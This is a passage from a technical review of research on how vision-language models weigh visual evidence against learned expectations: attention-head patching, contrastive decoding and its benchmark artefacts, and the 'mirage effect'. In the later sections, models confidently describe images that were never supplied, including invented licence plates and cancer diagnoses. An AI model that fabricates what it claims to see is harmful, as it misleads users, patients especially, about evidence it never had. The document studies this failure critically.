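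Ortu and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the output of each head and picked the 20 heads that most favoured visual answers and the 20 that most favoured answers from stored knowledge. Both groups were mostly in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the visual heads gave about 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the stored-knowledge heads and 22% for the average head.

To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers reduced the first group's attention to the image and increased the second group's attention to the text. This raised the share of common-knowledge answers in LLaVA-NeXT to 74%, while the opposite change lowered it to 16%. Adjusting 100 random heads had little effect, although random heads from the same late layers would have been a stricter comparison.

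When Ortu and colleagues erased the 10% to 30% of image patches that the visual heads attended to most, LLaVA-NeXT gave many more common-knowledge answers, while erasing random patches changed little. An attention map can therefore show which part of a picture matters, if it comes from heads known to influence the answer and erasing that part has the expected effect.

Suppressing these heads' attention to the image did not change accuracy on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains, but removing the image reduced accuracy to chance. Ortu and colleagues conclude that models use these heads specifically when the picture conflicts with stored knowledge. POPE may also be easier for other heads to handle.

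### One picture, two questions

Lietzow and colleagues showed five models a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and varied the question about the same picture. They asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The correct answer to the first question is the visual answer, blue, and the correct answer to the second is the prior answer, red.

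All five models were more than 86% accurate on the "here" question when the pictures were recoloured. They were also 92% to 96% accurate on the "usually" question when the strawberry was its normal colour. But when it was blue, accuracy on the "usually" question fell to between 18% (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) and 56% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B). The models mostly reported the visible colour, even though the question was about general knowledge.

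This is the reverse of the error with the five-legged dog. One reason may be that VLMs extract colour from a picture much more easily than number. Training may also contribute, since a training question that comes with a picture is presumably almost always about that picture. VLMs can rely on learned knowledge when they should use the picture, or on the picture when they should use learned knowledge.

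Lietzow and colleagues used activation patching to find out how a model switches between the two answers. They ran a model on both questions with the same picture, recorded its activations at the last position, and copied an activation from one run into the other. They did this in both directions, with whole layers, single attention heads and single MLP sublayers.

They measured the effect with a restoration score. Let D be the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the visible colour. Then:

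R = (D after patching − D of the run being patched) / (D of the run that supplied the activation − D of the run being patched)

A score of 0 means patching had no effect, and a score of 1 means it moved D fully to its value in the other run.

For example, suppose D is +2 for the "usually" question and −4 for the "here" question. Copying a head's activation from the "here" run into the "usually" run lowers D to −1. The restoration score is (−1 − 2)/(−4 − 2), or 0.5, and the answer changes from "red" to "blue". A score of 0.5 in the other direction would raise D from −4 to −1, and the answer would still be "blue". The same score can therefore accompany many changed answers in one direction and few in the other.

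Patching whole layers had most of its effect in the second half of the network. Copying from the "here" run took effect earlier than copying from the "usually" run. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, half of the answers changed from layer 18 with the "here" run and from layer 21 with the "usually" run. In LLaVA-NeXT, these layers were 12 and 31. Lietzow and colleagues interpret this as visual information arriving first and stored knowledge overriding it later.

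Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had scores that stood out clearly from the rest. Lietzow and colleagues divided these into promoting heads, which moved the answer towards the answer from the run they came from, and suppressing heads, which moved it away. The promoting heads made up 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads, and the researchers removed them all at once by setting their output at the last position to zero.

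| Model | Promoting heads removed | Pictures analysed, of 467 | "Usually" answers that changed | "Here" answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 73 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 212 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 80 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 8 of 208 | 121 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 12 of 672 | 177 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

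Without these heads, the models mostly gave the visible colour whichever question they were asked. In PaliGemma-3B, removing a single head changed 58.7% of the "usually" answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing any one head changed at most 9.4% of them, so the effect depended on many heads together.

Removing the suppressing heads changed only 0.5% to 19.2% of the "usually" answers. This suggests that removing just any heads would not produce the large effect, but the comparison is uneven because there were fewer suppressing heads than promoting ones. Lietzow and colleagues do not report removing random heads from the same layers, which would be a better control.

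### Routing heads and writing heads

To see what the heads do, Lietzow and colleagues took the difference between each head's outputs for the two questions and converted it into logits. For a few heads in late layers, the visible colour was among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples. These "writing" heads push directly towards an answer. For most of the other selected heads, the colour was almost never in the top 20, even though these heads affected the outcome. Lietzow and colleagues call them "routing" heads because they seem to control which information later layers receive.

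In the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads put 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image for the "here" question than for the "usually" question. In PaliGemma, the selected heads attended strongly to the image for both questions but picked up different information. A map of PaliGemma's attention would therefore barely differ between the two questions, even though removing the promoting heads changed most of its "usually" answers.

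Removing MLP sublayers had weaker effects. Ortu and colleagues found that MLP sublayers tend to favour stored knowledge, while attention heads tend to favour the picture. These results seem to conflict, but the two studies measured different things. An MLP sublayer can add a lot to the logit for "red" while depending on earlier heads to determine whether "red" is relevant. Lietzow and colleagues similarly suggest that MLP sublayers amplify stored knowledge after the heads have selected it.

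The pattern extended beyond colour. On 42 pictures of other oddities, such as a snowplough clearing sand, the same method found most of the same promoting heads. Removing the promoting heads it found changed between 38% and 59% of the answers based on learned knowledge and between 4% and 14% of those based on the image, although only 17 to 33 pictures per model were usable.

### Is vision really the default?

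Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from knowledge instead. Part of the asymmetry may come from how confident the models were in each answer. They often failed the "usually" question on recoloured pictures, so even their correct answers may have been only slightly more probable than the wrong ones, and therefore easy to overturn.

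The method of choosing heads matters too. As a check, Lietzow and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the picture, comparing a red strawberry with a blue one, which should pick out heads that carry the visible colour. They then removed the promoting heads they found this way.

| Model | "Usually" answers that changed | "Here" answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
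| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

In three of the five models, the asymmetry reversed, and removing the heads mainly disrupted visual answers. Lietzow and colleagues emphasise that even 40.6% is well below the 68% to 96% in the main experiment. This is fair evidence that visual answers are harder to disrupt, perhaps because more heads carry information about the visible colour. But a model's "default" depends partly on which heads are removed.

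*Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports the effect of removing the attention heads that contribute most to processing the image. A judge model rated 83% of captions as accurate before the removal, 78% with 10 heads missing and 66% with 20 missing. With 50 missing, the model was cut off from visual information and began to write generic captions based on its expectations of what pictures usually contain.

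The choice of examples is a more serious limitation for explaining the five-legged dog. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, which left 16% to 45% of the set. This ensures that there is a successful switch to study, but it excludes every case in which a model was asked about the picture and answered from knowledge. The experiment therefore shows how models retrieve knowledge when asked for it, but not why they rely on it when asked about the picture.

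### Why replacing the last position can seem to do nothing

These results appear to contradict those of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues. When they replaced the last position's activations, at least 90% of answers stayed the same and at most 1% switched from the visual answer to the prior answer. They concluded that this technique doesn't work for VLMs, because visual information is spread over many image tokens. But Lietzow and colleagues used it to change most answers, in one case by replacing a single head's output.

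The two experiments were designed to find different things. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked the same question about an image of a blue banana and an image of a yellow one. Halfway through the network, the two runs differ mostly in their image tokens. Replacing only the last position at that point leaves the blue banana encoded in the image tokens, so later heads can still read "blue" from them. Replacing the whole sequence removes that source, which is why it worked much better.

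Suppose two runs use the same picture but different questions. If the image tokens come before the question and can't attend to it, their activations are identical in both runs. Information about the question has to reach the last position before the model can answer, so replacing the activations there with those from the other run can switch the answer.

The effect of replacing activations also depends on the layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced them at one layer per model, usually just before the visual answer took the lead at the last position. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, they used layer 12, while the visual answer took the lead at layer 13.5 on average. At that stage, the last position often contained no settled answer to copy. Lietzow and colleagues changed only the picture but tested every layer, and found that replacing the last position worked, mostly in the second half of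 the network. It has to work by the final layer, because the last position's activations there determine the next token.

The technique can therefore work for VLMs, but the result depends on the layer at which researchers intervene, because visual information starts in the image tokens and reaches the last position in later layers.

### Comparison with top-down prediction

In predictive processing, later brain areas send predictions back to earlier ones, so an expectation can change the visual signal itself. The heads that Lietzow and colleagues found can't do this while the model computes a single token, because their output goes only to later layers. They are also mostly in the second half of the network. Once a model has written "red", that word can influence how the model uses the image when it writes later words, but if image tokens can't attend to later text, the word doesn't change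 the image tokens.

The experiment found a late effect of expectations, but it could also have missed earlier ones. Lietzow and colleagues intervened only at the last position, and they note that this may underestimate the influence of components that act while the model processes the image tokens.

The experiment found something closer to a change of task than to a change in perception. Someone holding a blue banana can say what colour it is and what colour bananas usually are, and the banana looks the same to them throughout. Their knowledge of bananas affects their answer only when the question requires it.

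The expectations behind the more puzzling errors are harder to suppress. People who adjust a banana until it looks grey tend to make it slightly blue, even though the task is about its appearance. Telling models to count only what they see removed only about an eighth of their prior answers on CounterCount. If the heads that retrieve knowledge on request also cause these errors, they must stay active when the question is about the picture. Removing them while a model counts the legs of a five-legged dog would test whether they cause the errors. If they do, and the model has counted the legs correctly, it should then answer "five".

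## Contrastive decoding and what its gains show

If a learned expectation pushes a VLM towards "four", cancelling that push should let the model give the answer the image supports. Contrastive decoding tries to cancel it without retraining the model or removing any of its parts. It runs the model on the real image and again on a degraded input, then uses the difference between the two sets of scores to correct the answer. Several studies report that this reduces hallucination, which here means describing things that an image doesn't show. Such gains would suggest that learned expectations cause the errors, but only if the correction works as intended.

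### Using noise to expose an expectation

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave VLMs a picture of a black banana and gradually covered it with random noise. As the noise increased, the models became less likely to answer "black" and favoured "yellow" and "green". Noise also made the models more likely to name objects common in a widely used set of training images. They concluded that a model's answers to a noisy image reveal its learned expectations.

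Their method chooses each token in four steps:

1. Run the model on the question and the image to get a logit for every token.
2. Run it again with a noisy copy of the image.
3. Combine the two logits for each token: z_cd = (1 + α) × z(image) − α × z(noisy image).
4. Turn the combined scores into probabilities and choose a token.

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, the value Leng and colleagues used, the corrected score is twice the score with the image, minus the score with noise.

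Suppose a user shows a model a picture of a blue banana and asks what color it is. With the clear image, "yellow" scores 5.0 and "blue" scores 4.5, so the model answers "yellow". When noise is added to the image, "yellow" still scores 5.0 but "blue" drops to 2.0. The corrected scores are 2 × 5.0 − 5.0 = 5.0 for "yellow" and 2 × 4.5 − 2.0 = 7.0 for "blue", so the model now answers "blue".

This works only because the noise lowered "blue" more than "yellow". The table shows what happens if it doesn't.

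| Effect of the noise | Yellow / blue, clear image | Yellow / blue, noisy image | Yellow / blue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers only "blue" | 5.0 / 4.5 | 5.0 / 2.0 | 5.0 / 7.0 |
| Lowers both equally | 5.0 / 4.5 | 3.0 / 2.5 | 7.0 / 6.5 |
| Lowers "yellow" more | 5.0 / 4.5 | 3.0 / 3.5 | 7.0 / 5.5 |

If both scores fall equally, "yellow" keeps its lead of 0.5, but if "yellow" falls more than the other score, the correction strengthens the mistake. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the gap between two answers changes by α times the difference between their falls.

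### The plausibility constraint

A model given a noisy image still gives high scores to grammatical, sensible words, so subtracting its scores can penalise those words and promote absurd ones. If a nonsense token scored −3 with the clear image and −14 with noise, its corrected score would be 8.0, higher than that of either colour.

Leng and colleagues prevent this with a plausibility constraint. A token stays in the running only if

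P(token | image) ≥ β × P(most probable token | image)

They set β to 0.1. In the banana example, "blue" is 61% as probable as "yellow" with the clear image, so it stays. The nonsense token is only 0.03% as probable, so the constraint removes it.

The constraint also removes right answers to which the model assigns a low probability. At this setting, the method can correct a mistake only if the right answer was already at least a tenth as probable as the leading one. For example, if the right answer is "five" but the model gives "four" 20 times the probability, "five" is removed before the subtraction.

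### Gains on POPE

Researchers have mostly tested contrastive decoding on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "yes" for half the questions. The other half ask about absent objects, which are chosen at random (the random setting), from common objects (popular), or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture (adversarial). Leng and colleagues used 27,000 questions about images from three datasets and found that contrastive decoding raised accuracy by up to 5.8 points.

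In their main comparison, the model sampled each answer according to its probability. They also tried greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5 with sampling. The false alarm rates, sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) are calculated from their published precision and recall, assuming Gaussian distributions of equal width.

| Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | d' | c |
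|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 83.3% | 72.8% | 6.2% | 2.14 | 0.46 |
| Random draw, contrastive | 87.7% | 83.3% | 7.8% | 2.38 | 0.23 |
| Greedy | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| Greedy, contrastive | 88.5% | 84.6% | 7.6% | 2.45 | 0.21 |

Greedy decoding alone provides most of the improvement over random sampling. Adding the contrastive correction to it raises accuracy by another 1.4 points but lowers sensitivity, the model's ability to tell present objects from absent ones. Accuracy rises because the model previously answered "yes" too rarely and now does so more often.

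### A push towards "yes"

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) examined this shift with greedy decoding. In the random setting on images from the COCO dataset, contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. In the adversarial setting on images from the GQA dataset, the share of "yes" answers was already 54.0%. Contrastive decoding raised it to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

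With noisy images, the model said "yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions and 41.3% of the GQA ones, so the noise did not make it hallucinate more objects. Its "no" answers may be reasonable, since a picture of noise doesn't contain the objects in question. Subtracting scores that favour "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes", whatever the real image shows.

To show how little contrastive decoding's gains had to do with hallucination, Yin and colleagues created two fake remedies. One added an instruction to answer "yes" if possible, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the COCO questions, the fake remedies scored 87.6% and 89.6% respectively, compared with 88.6% for contrastive decoding.

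Yin and colleagues also tested the plausibility constraint without any subtraction. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked about a phone that wasn't there and gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so a random draw would be wrong 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, and the model then always answers correctly. The constraint makes random draws behave much like greedy decoding.

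On the GQA questions, the constraint alone improved this model's accuracy over random draws by 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 for the full method. The constraint therefore accounts for nearly all the gain in the popular and adversarial settings and over half in the random setting. With greedy decoding, the subtraction raised the share of captions that mentioned a nonexistent object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

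### Does the correction target hallucinations?

Even if a method improves scores for the wrong reasons, it could still suppress some hallucinations. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether the correction treats hallucinations differently from correct answers. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 POPE questions and examined its "yes" answers, of which 257 were hallucinations because the object was absent and 3,453 were correct. A useful correction should reduce the model's preference for "yes" more in the hallucinated cases than in the correct ones.

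Ranking the answers by how strongly the noisy-image correction pushed against "yes" gave an AUC of 0.523 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55), barely above chance. The correction pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". On average, it added 3.32 to the log-odds of "yes" when the object was absent and 3.60 when it was present.

Two checks make this result hard to attribute to a weak test. An artificial correction based on a probe's estimate of whether the object was present reached an AUC of 0.885, so the test could detect a correction that worked. Bendre and colleagues also replaced the correction with a constant, adding 0.84 to the log-odds of "yes" for every question. This constant gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.04% for the noisy-image method.

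They chose that constant using the same questions, which gives it an advantage. But replacing each question's correction with the noisy-image method's average effect also did better, at 86.48%. The variation between questions, which would contain any information about the image, made the results worse.

The results for captions are similar. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the picture.

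| How the model chose words | Captions with a nonexistent object |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 57.4% |
| Noisy-image contrast with the constraint | 57.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% |
| Random numbers of similar size, with the constraint | 51.4% |
| Greedy | 50.0% |

The random numbers had a standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, too small to change the ranking of most candidate words, so this condition was probably close to using the constraint alone. The result shows that replacing the subtraction with numbers unrelated to the image did not worsen the model's performance, but it doesn't show that randomness reduces hallucination.

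Bendre and colleagues also report that the noisy-image correction raised the scores of 66.5% of the hallucinated objects in LLaVA's captions, compared with 61.1% of the real ones. This comparison is less convincing because a word is more likely to appear in the caption if its score goes up. Looking at the ten leading candidates at each step avoids much of this problem. Among those, the correction raised the scores of 49.7% of hallucinated objects and 53.3% of real ones, a very small difference in the intended direction.

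The analysis of individual yes/no answers covers only one older model. It is strong evidence against the original method on POPE, but not against every kind of contrastive decoding.

### Later variants

Researchers have since tried many other ways to produce the scores they subtract. *SECOND* (2025) contrasts versions of the image at different scales. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (Tong, Xia and Zhou, 2025) subtracts scores based on the image encoder's first layer, which captures edges and colours but little about whole objects. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's random COCO questions from 83.2% to 85.8%. Precision and recall both improved, so a push towards "yes" can't explain the gain.

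However, Tong and colleagues compared their method with random draws and also used the plausibility constraint. Leng and colleagues had reported 87.1% for the same model in the same setting with plain greedy decoding. In Tong and colleagues' tests, the original noisy-image method scored below random draws, at 82.3%, and made LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" less often. Even the direction of the method's effect may therefore depend on the implementation.

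Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of later variants. They agree that POPE scores can mislead, so they measured the correction's effect directly. For each of 2,000 photographs, they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B which of five objects was present, then checked whether the correction raised the right object's score relative to the average score of the wrong ones.

| Method | What changes in the second run | Questions where the right object gained | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
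|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | Noise added to the image | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | Misleading instruction added | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | Only the least informative image tokens kept | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | Visual information altered, guided by attention | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Adding a constant to all five options would leave the gaps between them unchanged, so these gains can't come from a uniform shift like the one on POPE. AvisC corrected 255 wrong answers and made only 15 right ones wrong. It also slightly improved the model's sensitivity on yes/no questions, where the model said yes more often when the object was present (76.0%, up from 74.4%) and less often when it was absent (7.0%, down from 8.1%). Bendre and colleagues did not test AvisC, so their results don't contradict this.

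The evidence for ICD is weaker. On InstructBLIP-13B, it favoured the right object on 5.6% of questions and cut accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. AvisC was more consistent, favouring the right object on at least 92% of questions in all four models.

A correction could also score well on this measure by making the model more confident in options it already rated as likely, since the right object usually starts with a higher probability than the average wrong one. The top option would stay the same, but answers sampled at random from the model's probabilities would be right more often. Chen and colleagues call their measure "sampling accuracy", so if they sampled answers this way, greater confidence may account for part of the gains.

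### Tests on counterfactual images

POPE uses ordinary photographs, where a wrong answer may have nothing to do with common knowledge. ViLP is closer to the five-legged dog example. Vo and colleagues list it among earlier counterfactual benchmarks and describe its 600 images as artificial and surreal. *MAGIC* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports ViLP results from *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). In those results, the noisy-image method raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 56.5% to 57.9% and LLaVA-NeXT's from 51.5% to 54.3%.

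The LLaVA-NeXT result is more informative because that model used greedy decoding from the start. Qwen2-VL's gain could come from making random draws more like greedy decoding, but that can't explain LLaVA-NeXT's. Both gains are small. The published percentages fit a test of 720 questions, which would make the gains 10 and 20 extra correct answers. The percentages also don't measure how many of the corrected mistakes were answers that matched the model's learned expectations.

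Tang and colleagues also selected questions that seem to depend on expectations, keeping those that a model answered wrongly and then answered the same way with the image's content removed. On these questions, the noisy-image method raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 6.1% to 17.1%. Gu and colleagues found a rise from 0.5% to 7.2% for the newer Qwen3-VL.

These increases look large partly because Tang and colleagues chose questions that the model had already failed, so almost any change to its answers would help. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and guessing among four options would score 25%. Across all six original datasets, the noisy-image method raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy by only 0.28 points and LLaVA-NeXT's by 0.20.

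Gu and colleagues' own method, MAGIC, applies a correction only when the two leading answers are close. They found that correcting more confident answers still helped on the selected questions but hurt performance on ordinary ones. With MAGIC, Qwen2-VL reached 29.1% on its selected questions, but its ViLP score did not change. Doing well on questions that a model answers the same way without the image therefore doesn't guarantee better answers about strange images.

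### What a gain can say about the cause

Even a method that worked exactly as intended would not show that an expectation was too strong. Suppose noise removes all the visual evidence, leaving only the expectation π. If the clear image adds evidence e, the log-odds with the image are π + e, and the corrected log-odds are

(1 + α)(π + e) − απ = π + (1 + α)e

Contrastive decoding leaves the expectation at full strength but multiplies the evidence by 1 + α. In the banana example, π is −3.0 and e is +2.5, so with α = 1 the corrected value is −3.0 + 5.0 = +2.0 in favour of "blue".

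Doubling the evidence would help in each of the three cases in the dog example, so a successful correction doesn't show what caused the error. Weak evidence, underweighted evidence and an unusually strong expectation each led to odds of 2 to 1 in favor of "four". Doubling the evidence on the log-odds scale changes the odds to favor "five" in all three cases, by 5 to 1 in the first two and 50 to 1 in the third.

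When contrastive decoding fails to correct an error, a learned expectation may still be the cause, because noise can hide whatever in the image triggers it. For example, if a question about CounterCount's four-legged parrot calls it only "this animal", a model given a noisy image may favour "four", the usual number for mammals. With the clear image, which shows a parrot, the model favours "two". Subtracting the noisy scores then penalises "four", the right answer, and leaves the expectation about parrots untouched. The original method is better suited to expectations triggered by the question's wording, but naming the animal made little difference to models' errors on CounterCount.

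Using the ordinary parrot as the second image would avoid this problem, since both images would trigger the same expectation and only the extra legs would differ. But it might not help much, because in Zhou and colleagues' pairs of pictures, the altered detail raised the log-odds of the new count by only 0.30 on average. At α = 1, the correction would add another 0.30, so overturning a lead of 2.0 would take an α of almost 7.

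A convincing test would need to track how often the model gives the prior answer. On PriVE-Bench's counterfactual counting questions, Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B gave the right answer 13.0% of the time and the prior answer 85.8%. A correction that reduces the influence of expectations should turn many of those prior answers into right ones without lowering accuracy on the ordinary images. A correction that merely favours unusual numbers would also do better on the altered images, but it would miscount ordinary animals.

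## Descriptions of images that were never supplied

If someone asks a VLM how many legs the dog in a photograph has but forgets to attach the photograph, the model has no visual evidence to lose or underweight. The evidence term in the Bayesian sum is zero, so only the expectation remains. A good answer would say that dogs usually have four legs but that no photograph was attached. VLMs often answer as if they had received the photograph, and may describe it in detail.

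In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the term "mirage effect" for a model's confident description of an image that nobody supplied. They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input. A mirage may be accurate by luck, since "the lungs are clear" could well be true of the X-ray the user meant to send.

### Phantom-0

To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that don't exist, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, including brain scans, licence plates and floor plans. They sent only the text of each question, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage.

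The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

Many of the invented details were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

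The judge checked whether a response admitted the image was missing or expressed doubt, but not whether it described an image. A confident answer in general terms would therefore also count as a mirage. The questions are also leading, because they assume an image is present. But people who believe they have attached a picture ask questions in the same way, so Phantom-0 is a reasonable test of what happens when an upload fails.

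Asadi and colleagues found fewer mirages in the companies' chat apps than in the programming interfaces they used for the main test, and suspect that the apps have extra safeguards. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed the difference, perhaps because it gave the models a false reason to assume an image was present.

### Why the invented patients are often ill

In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin photograph, electrocardiogram, brain scan, chest X-ray or pathology slide that they falsely said was attached. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and responses with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The model often diagnosed melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

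Some of this skew may reflect a sensible expectation. People who ask for a diagnosis of "my skin mole" are more likely to have a disease than people in general, and asking for a "final diagnosis" suggests there is something to find. The larger fault is how the model reports this expectation. Suppose it gives melanoma a probability of 20%. An accurate answer would include that figure, but a model that draws one diagnosis at random and then describes a matching picture will confidently report melanoma to one user in five.

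Asadi and colleagues ran this test on only one model, so it doesn't show that mirages are generally biased towards disease. In one of their other examples, GPT-5 described a chest X-ray as normal when none had been supplied.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six established benchmarks and tested four models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The prompts required an answer, and several required the models to select exactly one option. The scores therefore measure how predictable the answers are from the text, not how readily a model invents image details.

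The 70% to 80% figure also includes lucky guesses. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 50/80 of its accuracy, or about 63%. The table shows the effect of subtracting the accuracy expected from chance. The scores without images come from counts that Asadi and colleagues published for three of the benchmarks. The last column assumes five options per question for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four for MMMU-Pro.

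| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
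| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Asadi and colleagues state that models always scored more without images than they gained from having them. Their own figures contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical and microscopy benchmarks. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained another 36.7 points with them. The images clearly help, but the text still reveals a lot about the answers, even in MMMU-Pro, whose designers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

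As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Only about a quarter of the questions in each of the three benchmarks remained. Lucky guesses account for part of the loss. If three models picked independently at random from five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions.

B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong from the text alone, so it selects cases in which the expectation misleads, like the five-legged dog. On the MicroVQA questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. This may mean that the misleading expectation still influenced its answers when it had the image, though these may also be the hardest questions.

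### The text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 of the questions with their answers. On test questions it had not trained on, it outperformed every leading VLM in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

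When a model answers questions about an X-ray it was never given, its score must come from patterns in the questions and answers. Suppose a benchmark often asks whether a lung has collapsed, and the right answer is "no" nine times out of ten. A model that has learned to always answer "no" will score 90% on those questions, while a radiologist who examines each X-ray and gets one in eight wrong will score 87.5%. Using new test questions prevents the model from relying on memorised answers, but it can still score well without the X-rays if the new questions follow the same patterns as the old ones.

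The radiologists had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's answers, and the patterns in those answers would be of little use to them in a clinic, where they have to find the one patient in ten whose lung has collapsed. The result therefore shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without being able to read X-rays. This undermines claims that a VLM is better than radiologists because it outscored them on this test, but it doesn't show that those VLMs ignored the images.

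### Does being told to guess change how a model works?

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 a question without its image. In one, they kept the usual prompt, which still referred to an image. In the other, they added that the image had been removed and told the model to give its best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower with the added instruction on all three benchmarks they tested. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subject categories, higher in five and equal in two. If the categories were independent and the instruction made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

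They infer that the model has two modes, one in which it is told to guess and reasons cautiously from the text, and another in which it assumes it has been given an image and also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark.

The drop in accuracy is probably real, but it doesn't establish two modes. The added instruction also asked for a reason and told the model to rely on its knowledge, and either request could change the answers. A model that has to justify a guess may choose the option easiest to defend instead of the one it rates most probable. The same process could then produce both sets of answers. To help separate these effects, one prompt could ask for a reason without mentioning the missing image, and another could mention the missing image without asking for a guess. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism, and they tested their account on only one model.

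### Looking for mirages when an image is present

A model could also receive an X-ray, ignore it, and write the report it would have written without one. In *Mirage Probes* (2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues tried to detect this from the internal activations of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers ran each question with and without its image, then labelled the response given with the image. They labelled it "mirage-like" if the response without the image gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the response without the image stated that one was needed. They also reworded each question four times to find pairs in which the image and meaning stayed the same but the label changed. Probes trained on these pairs are less able to succeed by detecting the topic.

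Linear probes on the residual stream predicted the label with 57% to 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 45% to 67%. The activations therefore seem to contain a little information that the words don't, but some of the datasets were tiny. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, there were only 18 paired examples, and the probe reached 68% accuracy compared with 67% for the word classifier.

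Ben-Levi and colleagues report much higher accuracy, 71% to 97%, for probes trained on the difference between the activations with and without the image. But these probes use data from the run without the image, which also determines the label. If a model gives almost the same response in both runs, its activations will also tend to be similar, so the probes may just be recovering the labelling rule.

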